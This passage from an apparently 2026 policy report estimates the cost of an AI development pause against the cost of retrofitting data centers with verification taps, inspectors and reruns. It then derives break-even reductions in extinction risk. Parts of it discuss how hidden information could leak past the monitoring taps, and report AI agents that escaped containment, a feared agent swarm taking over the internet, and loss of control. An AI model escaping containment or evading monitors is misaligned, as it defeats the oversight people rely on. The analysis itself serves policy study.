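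IFP does not put a price on the full data center. At Cankaya's prices, one with 10,000 H100s would cost about $470 million, including perhaps $13 million for verification equipment. The owner could recover much of the cost by serving customers. Running the site would show how much the checks slow real services, how many staff they need and how often they raise false alarms. These measurements would improve the estimate of the total cost more than another list of parts would.

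### A world total

The low estimate uses the $700 billion of existing data centers and the unadjusted published prices for parts. To allow for growth, the middle estimate adds half a year's worldwide capital spending to that base, and the high estimate adds a full year's. They also raise the cost of taps and shielding by 50% and 100%, respectively, to cover installation, testing and spares. These allowances are guesses.

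| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of data centers | $700 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Taps, parts only | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Shielding, parts only | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Added for installation | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Checking clusters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| **Upfront cost** | **$5 billion** | **$32 billion** | **$146 billion** |
| Slower computing, per year | $1.8 billion | $15 billion | $43 billion |
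| Guards and inspectors, per year | $1 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Racks destroyed, per year | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| **Running cost per year** | **$3 billion** | **$18 billion** | **$57 billion** |

In the low, middle and high estimates, slower computing and memory wipes together reduce output by 1%, 5% and 10%, and inspectors destroy 60, 300 and 1,500 racks a year. The low estimate has 100 sites with 50 staff each, the middle estimate has 100 sites with 100 staff each, and the high estimate has 200 sites with 200 staff each.

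The low estimate of the upfront cost agrees with Kokotajlo's estimate of single-digit billions. The middle estimate is 2.7% of the value of the data centers, and the high estimate is 8.6%. The *System Overview* expects companies and governments to accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Engineers have tested this equipment only in small pilots, and *Plan A* says in its suggestions for further work that the capacity to refit data centers for inference is only partly in progress. Splitting the light on the fastest fibers could also make links fail more often, but nobody has measured the effect across a whole data center.

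It is also uncertain whether manufacturers could supply enough optical switches. At one switch for every 256 GPUs, 15 million H100s would need about 58,600. The industry made about 10,000 in 2023, and forecasters expect it to make a little over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya's own parts list includes 390,600 switches, which matches the 100 million H100s' worth of chips that Epoch AI expects by 2027. Refitting all of them at once would push prices up, though governments could start with the cheap outside taps, which don't need these switches.

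Newer racks could make some of the equipment obsolete. Inside them, chips communicate over copper wires, which a glass splitter can't tap. Cankaya thinks a planned Nvidia rack with 576 GPUs could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026 without sending the training traffic through any tap between racks. Verifiers would then have to rely on taps on storage and outside connections, or persuade chip makers to build taps into their switches. The second option would take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

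False alarms could also add to the cost. If operators worldwide ran millions of reruns a day, a technical error in one rerun per million would produce several apparent violations daily. Investigating each one would take staff time and might expose more of the operator's data, but ignoring them would let a cheater blame a real violation on a technical error.

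## How does the cost of the pause compare with the cost of verification?

In the middle case, a twelve-month full switch-off would cost about $760 billion, roughly seven times the cost of verification, which includes refitting the world's AI data centers and running the checks for four years. A twelve-month training halt would cost less than twice as much as verification, and a six-month halt would cost less than verification. A pause-and-verify plan involves both costs, so the comparison is mainly useful for timing, because it indicates how much governments could save by having the equipment ready before a pause begins.

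### The assumptions

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sales when the halt begins, per month | $9 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Yearly growth in sales and surplus | None | Doubles | Triples |
| Avoidable costs, share of sales | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Machines needed per dollar of extra sales | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Users' loss in a full switch-off, per month | $8 billion | $27 billion | $76 billion |
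| Output lost by idle builders and suppliers, per month | $0 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Share of surplus growth that needs new models | Half | Half | Half |
| Time for delayed models to catch up | Half the halt | Same as the halt | Twice the halt |
| Lost use that customers make up later | 20% | None | None |
| Sales missing at the restart, returning over a year | None | None | 20% |
| Refitting data centers | $5 billion | $32 billion | $146 billion |
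| Running the checks, per year | $3 billion | $18 billion | $57 billion |

Only the figure for idle builders is new. The earlier estimate of $90 billion a year covered American output alone and assumed that all construction stopped. Companies worldwide spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI data centers. If half of that spending stopped, and a quarter of the affected workers and factories stayed idle, the loss would be $125 billion a year, or about $10 billion a month.

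### What each halt would cost

In the staged restart below, all compute is off for the first third of the period and then returns steadily, as in the prepared and partly prepared schedules. Reopened sites serve customers but do no development until every site is back. The table uses the middle values, in billions of dollars before discounting. A minus sign marks a gain.

| Halt | Company surplus | User surplus | Permanent investment losses | Delay | Total |
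|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full switch-off, 6 months | 88 | 162 | 60 | 30 | **340** |
| Full switch-off, 12 months | 194 | 324 | 120 | 120 | **758** |
| Full switch-off, 18 months | 325 | 486 | 180 | 270 | **1,261** |
| Staged restart, 6 months | 57 | 108 | 40 | 46 | **251** |
| Staged restart, 12 months | 122 | 216 | 80 | 182 | **600** |
| Staged restart, 18 months | 198 | 324 | 120 | 410 | **1,052** |
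| Training halt, 6 months | 0 | −33 | 0 | 60 | **27** |
| Training halt, 12 months | 0 | −67 | 0 | 240 | **173** |
| Training halt, 18 months | 0 | −100 | 0 | 540 | **440** |

The company surplus for an eighteen-month full switch-off works out as follows:

- Sales of $15 billion a month, growing to 2.828 times that level, would have brought in 15 × (2.828 − 1) / 0.05776 = $475 billion.
- Subtracting 10% for avoidable costs leaves about $427 billion.
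- Without growth, sales would have been 18 × $15 billion = $270 billion, so growth accounts for $205 billion.
- Companies save the roughly $102 billion of extra machines they would have needed to earn that $205 billion.
- The loss is $427 billion − $102 billion = $325 billion.

The total for a twelve-month full switch-off is $758 billion. This is the $678 billion given earlier, plus $120 billion for idle builders, minus the $40 billion saved on machines.

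Delay costs rise with the square of the halt's length, because a halt twice as long leaves models twice as far behind and the gap takes twice as long to close. An eighteen-month training halt therefore costs more than a six-month full switch-off, even though customers keep their service throughout the training halt. The six-month training halt costs little only if companies use the freed chips to serve more customers. Otherwise it would cost $60 billion.

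The table leaves out restart costs, such as repairs and rehiring, and the risk of a financial crisis. A 10% chance of losing 3% of US output, the example used earlier, would add $96 billion to the cost of a twelve-month switch-off. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned in October that any slowdown in the AI industry "would be felt across the world," according to The Express Tribune's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).

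Market rents provide a partial check on the table's estimates. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of how to power new sites, values idle compute by multiplying the number of chips by the idle hours and the market rent per hour. The world has chips equal to about 15 million H100s. At $2.50 an hour each, they would rent for $329 billion over a year, or about $315 billion after subtracting electricity. Rent covers chips used for development as well as those serving customers, so the closest match in the table is the $314 billion total for company surplus plus delay. The agreement is partly luck, since the $2.50 is an assumed price. Rent also leaves out users' surplus, the largest column.

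### The two bills side by side

Over four years, roughly the working life of a chip, refitting and checking would cost $104 billion in the middle case. The next table divides the cost of each halt by that amount.

| Cost of halt ÷ cost of verification | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full switch-off | 3.3 | 7.3 | 12.1 |
| Staged restart | 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| Training halt | 0.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

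A twelve-month full switch-off would cost 24 times as much as the $32 billion upfront cost of verification. This ratio is larger than one based on the total cost of verification, but less useful, because it leaves out slower computing and inspectors' pay, which make up most of that total.

The ratio also depends on the value of existing data centers. The middle estimate uses $1.2 trillion, but Collins (2026), in *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, puts spending on AI infrastructure so far at $1.5 trillion. Scaling up both parts of the verification cost to match would raise the total to about $130 billion and lower the ratio from 7.3 to 5.8.

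Using the low value of every input for the pause and the high value for verification, a twelve-month switch-off would cost $163 billion and verification $374 billion. With the opposite choices, the pause would cost $2.8 trillion and verification $17 billion. The pause could therefore cost anywhere from less than half as much as verification to more than 160 times as much, although either extreme requires every guess to be wrong in a way that moves the ratio in the same direction.

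### Which assumption matters most?

Each row below changes one input for the twelve-month full switch-off and leaves the others at their middle values. Changing growth or user surplus also changes the delay column, because both affect what new models would have been worth.

| Input changed | Lower total | Higher total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth: none, or tripling | $606 billion | $905 billion | $299 billion |
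| User surplus: $8 billion or $76 billion a month | $475 billion | $1,495 billion | $1,020 billion |
| Duration: 6 or 18 months | $340 billion | $1,261 billion | $921 billion |
| Recovery: fast or slow | $633 billion | $910 billion | $277 billion |

User surplus changes the total most, closely followed by duration. Governments can do something about duration, while user surplus can only be measured better.

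Some recent evidence supports a large user surplus. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only about 2.9% paid for a major AI service in April. Consumers were very sensitive to price and cared much more about having AI at all than about which company provided it. Competition should therefore hold prices down and leave users with much of the benefit.

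American consumers' surplus has also kept growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at $183 billion a year in July 2026, 58% higher than a year earlier. Users' total loss over a twelve-month switch-off would be about $324 billion if their monthly loss stayed constant, and about $411 billion if it also grew by 58% over that time.

There is also evidence against the highest values. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on overall productivity appears small so far. Much larger figures usually describe what AI could do. McKinsey estimates that AI could be worth $2.52 trillion a year across selected work tasks, or $210 billion a month (EconoTimes, *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs*, 2026). That is nearly three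 times the high estimate for users, but companies do not yet get most of that value, so they could not lose it in a halt. McKinsey's figure also drops by a third if AI costs 30% more.

Faster revenue growth adds only moderately to company losses over twelve months, partly because companies would have had to buy more machines to achieve it. Over eighteen months it has a much larger effect. Growth rates can also change sharply. Nolan reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

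In the recovery test's fast case, models catch up in six months and users make up a fifth of their lost use. In the slow case, models take two years to catch up and a fifth of sales are missing at first. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also finds that a company can catch up after a pause if its compute keeps growing. Stopping construction would make catching up harder, so high investment losses and slow recovery would tend to occur together.

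A delay that researchers never made up would outweigh everything else in the table. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a "substantial" scenario in which AI raises US output by 8% by 2030. Getting that gain a year late would cost about $2.6 trillion, or $1.3 trillion if half of the gain depends on new models. The paper's modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030, while growth reaches 15% a year in its extreme scenario. The choice of scenario changes the estimated cost more than any other input does.

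The ratio, unlike the total, is most sensitive to the cost of verification. If the pause costs $758 billion, its middle value, the ratio is 45 when verification costs $17 billion and 2 when it costs $374 billion. A pilot that measured how much the checks slow down real services would therefore narrow the range of ratios more than a better revenue forecast would.

### When does preparing early pay?

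Preparation saves money only if governments eventually order a pause. It pays when

chance of a pause × months saved × monthly cost > cost of preparing

If a pause costs $10 billion a month, a 5% chance of shortening it by six months gives an expected saving of $3 billion. These three inputs are invented. In the middle case, a full switch-off costs companies and users about $40 billion a month and idle builders another $10 billion. At that total of $50 billion a month, the same 5% chance of saving six months gives an expected saving of $15 billion.

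Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance, so it is more useful to work out how high it must be to justify each kind of preparation. The answer varies greatly. The earlier schedules gave 22 equivalent months for an unprepared halt, 12 for a partly prepared one and 6 for a prepared one. If the equipment were already installed, a switch-off might last only days or weeks.

| Step, each added to the one before | Cost | Equivalent months saved | Chance needed |
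|---|---|---|---|
| Research, pilots and a working design | $1 billion | 10 | 0.2% |
| Stockpiling equipment and training inspectors | $34 billion | 6 | 11% |
| Installing it and running the checks for four years | $72 billion | 6 | 24% |

The $1 billion is an assumption. It would cover a test data center with 10,000 chips, at about $470 million, and leave a similar amount for prototypes and staff. The chance in each row is the probability that governments order a pause while the preparation is still useful. A stockpile may be useful for only a few years, because new chips could make the equipment obsolete.

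So research is worth its cost even if a pause is very unlikely. If a month of switch-off cost only $15 billion, as in the low case, research would still need just a 0.7% chance of a pause to be worthwhile, while a stockpile would need a 38% chance. IFP describes such preparation as a way to "create option value" for international cooperation, and research appears to be a very cheap first step. Running the checks everywhere in advance is much harder to justify by the shorter pause alone, though governments might want the checks for other reasons.

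Waiting raises the cost of both the pause and verification. The blog post *we need a hardware moratorium now* argues that the economic and political cost of stopping grows exponentially. In the middle case, another year of growth would raise the monthly cost of a switch-off from about $50 billion to $64 billion, even if users' losses stayed the same. Another year of construction would also add close to $1 trillion of data centers to refit.

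Preparation also saves money if it lets governments go straight to a training halt. Over twelve months, a halt would cost $173 billion, compared with $600 billion for a staged restart. At a 5% chance, the expected saving is about $21 billion.

### When cheap equipment doesn't help

One month of full switch-off costs more than the entire refit under the middle estimate. Paying double for the equipment would be worth it if that brought the restart forward by a month, but spending more may not speed up the restart.

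Some steps, such as joint testing, take time whatever the budget. Others depend on unanswered technical questions. Cankaya's rough estimate is that 100 bits a second of hidden information could get past the taps on a site's outside connections. He calls checking this estimate the most important open question for deciding whether those taps are enough by themselves. If tests found a much higher rate, governments would need more expensive taps inside the building, and the restart would probably come later.

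Views on untested verification methods can change quickly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* originally called it an open question whether sites could be quickly retrofitted with checks that they run only inference. In a later edit, the author thought engineers could develop such checks on short notice and expected prototypes of some within months.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that what is missing is political will. It proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to AI companies, along with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors would use monitoring systems that the companies already run. If this works, governments could avoid most of the spending on equipment and most of the shutdown, but secrets would be exposed, a harm that none of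 the tables include. The proposal seems better suited to a crisis in which both governments badly want a deal than to one in which either is looking for a reason to refuse.

Cheap monitoring may still help countries trust each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. When the pause begins, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. As both countries add chips, that falls to under six months by the end of the second year. The leader then has less time to react to cheating, so the countries need more monitoring to deter it. Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

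In Gan's main example, that point comes at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The unprepared schedule takes 28 months to restore full capacity, which is longer than cooperation lasts in the main example but shorter than it lasts when monitoring costs half as much. The dates are illustrative, and the model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in, which could matter more to governments.

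Governments may also order a halt for reasons that verification can't address. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI's two training halts followed failures to contain its agents, and network taps would not have shortened either those halts or Anthropic's suspension.

Suppose verification takes six months to set up, but governments also want a year of safety research before development resumes. Having the equipment ready would save about $300 billion by letting customers keep their services for the first six months. All of that saving would come from replacing a switch-off with a training halt, since the year of research would be no shorter.

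### Other published totals

Few people have tried to estimate the cost of a pause. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked in September how much benefit would be lost per unit of time if frontier training were halted, and said he had not seen great analysis of the question.

The main published total comes from *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), by the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey. He modeled a two-year pause, beginning in 2028, that cuts training spending by 90% and slows progress in AI capabilities fivefold. His median estimate is that AI companies would lose revenue with a present value of about $112 trillion by 2040. That is nearly 150 times this report's estimate of the cost of a twelve-month full switch-off, even though his pause leaves existing services running.

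In McCluskey's model, over 99% of the lost revenue, before discounting, comes after the two-year pause ends. He assumes that later regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted rate, so the gap with the no-pause scenario keeps widening. Without a pause, AI revenue reaches about $200 trillion a year by 2040, more than six times current US output. His $112 trillion estimate therefore mainly measures the cost of lasting restrictions if AI transforms the economy.

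In his model, the industry loses $1.8 trillion of revenue during the two-year pause itself, still about four times the cost of the eighteen-month training halt. His pause is longer and starts later, when the industry is much larger. His figure for 2026 revenue is $570 billion, about three times the $180 billion a year assumed here, probably because it covers more than final sales of AI services. He also counts revenue without subtracting avoidable costs or adding users' surplus.

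McCluskey separately estimates that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would initially fall by 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion that overlaps with the lost revenue. The initial fall barely depends on the length of the pause. It is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. Investors in his model care mostly about growth over the following decade, while this report's estimates depend heavily on how many months customers go without services.

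The economist Justin Wolfers says in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026) that everything invested in AI amounts to only a year or two of US economic growth, and that Americans should be more comfortable with losing that bet. Most of that money is a sunk cost, so it measures what investors have at stake rather than what a halt would destroy. The $758 billion cost of a twelve-month switch-off is about 2.4% of annual US output, or roughly one year's growth, and the loss would be spread over the whole world.

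## How much risk reduction would justify the cost?

A pause is justified if the expected harm it prevents outweighs its cost. To break even, a twelve-month full switch-off would need to lower the probability of a catastrophe that killed everyone by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The required reduction would be far larger if the disaster were smaller, or if the pause also delayed life-saving medicine.

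### The break-even rule

Let C be the cost of the pause, V the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and Δp the amount by which the pause lowers its probability. The expected benefit is Δp × V, so the pause is worth it when

Δp > C / V

Most of V is usually the value of lives. US agencies value each death a policy prevents at about $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*). The table assumes a worldwide average of $1.5 million per life, because incomes elsewhere are mostly lower. For eight billion people, that comes to $12,000 trillion. The last two columns use the middle cost estimates of $173 billion for a twelve-month training halt and $758 billion for a twelve-month full switch-off.

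| Catastrophe | V | Fall in probability needed, training halt | Fall needed, full switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic damage, no deaths | $0.5 trillion | 35 points | Never worth it |
| 7 million deaths, about the toll of Covid-19 | $10.5 trillion | 1.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Everyone now alive dies | $12,000 trillion | 0.0014 points | 0.0063 points |
| The same, also counting some future people | $36,000 trillion | 0.0005 points | 0.0021 points |

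The first row resembles a danger that Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A full switch-off would cost more than that attack, so this danger alone would not justify one economically. The case for an expensive pause therefore depends mainly on the risk of catastrophes that kill a very large number of people.

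Even a much larger cost would be justified by a modest reduction in extinction risk. McCluskey's estimate of $112 trillion in lost AI revenue gives a break-even of 0.9 percentage points. Including the cost of verification raises the break-even for the full switch-off by about a seventh. But $12,000 trillion is roughly a hundred times the world's yearly output, and agencies designed the $10 million figure to weigh money against small risks to a few people, so using it for extinction is questionable.

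The rule assumes that the pause prevents the catastrophe. If the pause only delayed it by a year, each person would gain one year of life instead of perhaps 40. A year of life for everyone would be worth about $300 trillion, so the full switch-off would be worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe it postponed were above 0.25%.

### Jones's estimate

Stanford economist Charles Jones begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large, so Jones asks how much it would make sense to spend on reducing it.

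In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. At the end of ten years there is a single chance of extinction, δ, which falls as safety spending x rises:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α measures how well spending works. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

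| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations count | 29.5% |

In the last row, V triples because it also counts a future population the size of today's, with each of those lives valued at twice the average for people now alive. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

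The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the break-even rule. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, but in the model it would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The January 2025 draft appears to count the cost of one year of spending but the safety benefit of all ten. If the model included the cost of all ten years, the optimal spending at a 1% starting risk would be zero, and an optimum of 15.8% would require a starting risk of 10%.

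Some experts put the risk that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In the later published version, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

The basic method is still useful for judging a pause. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, or $34 trillion to all of them. Even if Americans bore the whole $758 billion cost of a switch-off and counted only their own lives, the switch-off would break even if it reduced their risk of death by about 0.022 percentage points.

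### Deaths while the world waits

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a pause made that happen a year late. The 6.2 million extra deaths would add $9.3 trillion to the cost of the pause. To justify its cost, a twelve-month switch-off would then have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points, about 13 times the reduction needed when these deaths aren't counted.

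In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the much stronger assumption that AI far more capable than people could stop aging and raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. On that assumption, launching it immediately would raise average life expectancy even if the chance of it killing everyone were as high as 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

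Waiting can still be better than launching at once. In Bostrom's basic model, another year's wait is worthwhile if

fall in risk during the year > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

where p is the risk of catastrophe, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ is the rate after it. At a 10% risk, his death rates imply that a year's delay must lower the risk by about 2.2 points. But his m₀ of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. He chose it to match the average remaining lifespan, which makes short waits look too costly. With the real death rate, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 points. That is still around 100 times the break-even based on the switch-off's economic cost.

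A policy with a good average outcome can also carry a serious risk of disaster. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent". Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. When he assumes that people are more reluctant to risk the years of life they already have, the best waiting times get longer.

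The acceptable risk also depends on how much people value extra consumption. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. If people valued each percentage increase in consumption equally, they would accept a 33% risk. If the value of extra consumption fell faster as they got richer, they would accept 2% or less. These more cautious people might still accept 25% if AI also halved death rates, since they would be trading one risk of dying for another.

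Bostrom's paper counts only people who are already alive. Including future generations favors waiting, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay of a few years would do most of them very little harm.

### What could a year of pausing achieve?

No one has measured how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk, so the estimates rely on judgment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate coding. It uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of losing control if development continues at full speed. The table applies the paper's formula to a twelve-month pause at the start of the scenario.

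| During the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| All compute serves customers, and safety research runs at half its usual pace | 57% |
| Safety research continues at its usual pace | 40% |
| Compute freed from development goes to safety research | 15% |

The paper assumes the 40% in order to work out how productive safety research is, so the table is better evidence about what to do during a pause than about how much risk a pause would remove. A full switch-off is the most expensive halt, but it would probably reduce the risk less than any of the pauses in the table, because researchers would have no frontier models to study. It may therefore also reduce risk the least per month. Its main benefit would be to make a longer, verified slowdown possible.

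The best time to pause is also uncertain. In this scenario an early pause is usually best, since what researchers learn protects every later model. But if the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest once researchers can study the most advanced system itself, so he favors moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

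### Slow down, pause or stop

Amodei wants companies to slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

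He does support a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. That would cost much less than a year's halt, but it would leave less time for safety research.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and so probably requires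 an international agreement. Amodei is more hopeful about what careful companies can achieve, so in his view a pause would remove less risk.

MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, mean giving up useful AI capabilities, and end the American lead. They think racing is more dangerous, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

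That position is easy to defend in terms of money but harder in terms of lives. At a 10% risk of extinction, even a halt costing $112 trillion would break even if it removed a tenth of the risk. But at today's rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a twenty-year halt, while a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If superintelligence would have prevented nearly all ordinary deaths, a halt that long would be worse for people alive today unless the risk were well above 10%. MIRI's researchers do expect a higher risk, and anyone who also values future generations could support the halt at a lower one.

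### Countries outside the deal

Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, might last a couple of years before someone else did. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in exchange for joining, and using sanctions if that fails.

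*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that whether racing is in a country's interest depends on how bad a loss of control would be, though some critics argue that it always is. A simplified version of the model has two evenly matched countries. Winning the race gives a country a payoff of 1, losing gives it 0, and a catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs by H. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused to make its AI safe.

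- If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5.
- If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins and gets 0.85 − 0.15H. The other gets −0.15H.
- If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15H.

A country whose rival has paused gains from racing only if 0.85 − 0.15H is more than 0.5, that is, if H is below about 2.3. If H is higher, it does better to pause too. But if its rival is racing, pausing gives up the chance of winning without removing the danger, so it will race as well. Both countries may therefore want a joint pause but still race because neither trusts the other to pause, and verification could provide that trust.

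In the full model, a country that is ahead may choose to pause while one that is behind keeps going. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable joint pause look limited now, though they see growing concern about AI as a reason for hope.

A deal could also help the weaker side catch up. Forethought points out that in Plan A the American share of the world's AI compute falls from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%, and companies publish their algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. Forethought still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

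According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions without giving up its lead over China, because it is far enough ahead and has other ways to hold China back. He backs three bills in Congress for this purpose.

### A badly run pause

Bostrom warns that if a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. A temporary ban could also become permanent, so that people never got the benefits of AI.

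Amodei thinks the first of these problems applied to the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling advanced AI. He believes that today's models are very informative and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Governments could also protect public support by saying in advance what research they want done and what would end the pause.

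The chance that a pause would raise the risk of extinction matters more than the pause's exact cost. Suppose a twelve-month switch-off had a 60% chance of lowering that risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction would be 0.2 percentage points, about 30 times the reduction needed to justify the cost. If the chances were even, the expected reduction would be zero, which would not justify any cost.

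### Chips that pile up

In Plan A, countries hold back improvements in AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centers. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought compares it to dry tinder, because a race that began after the deal broke down could use all of it. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of k, then

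Speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ k)

A breakdown in 2033 would make the explosion 25 times as fast, so a year's progress could take two weeks. A breakdown in 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, and the same progress could take less than a day.

A shorter pause has the same problem on a smaller scale. Compute grows about fivefold a year in the early years of Plan A. If it grew that fast during a pause, a later explosion would be 1.8 times as fast after a six-month pause, 3.1 times after twelve months and 5.4 times after eighteen. An explosion that would have taken a year without a pause would take about four months after a twelve-month pause.

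Plan A is meant to deter cheating by putting each country's data centers within the other's reach. Most American ones would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and most Chinese ones would be in Canada, where the US could do the same. Forethought doubts that this would work, because a cheater might finish before anyone noticed, and the other country would have to accept losing its own data centers too, which would do immediate and enormous harm to its economy.

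How much this objection matters depends on the danger without a deal. Forethought says that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if the risk would otherwise be 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could make things much worse.

Forethought therefore leans towards stopping the growth of compute and improving software slowly instead. Secret projects could steal software more easily than chips, and the resulting AI might be harder to oversee. But governments could allow more chips later if this went badly, whereas persuading them to destroy data centers already built would be very hard. In the middle case, idle builders and suppliers would cost about $120 billion over a year. By the break-even rule, stopping construction would be worth that cost if it lowered the risk of extinction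 by 0.001 points.
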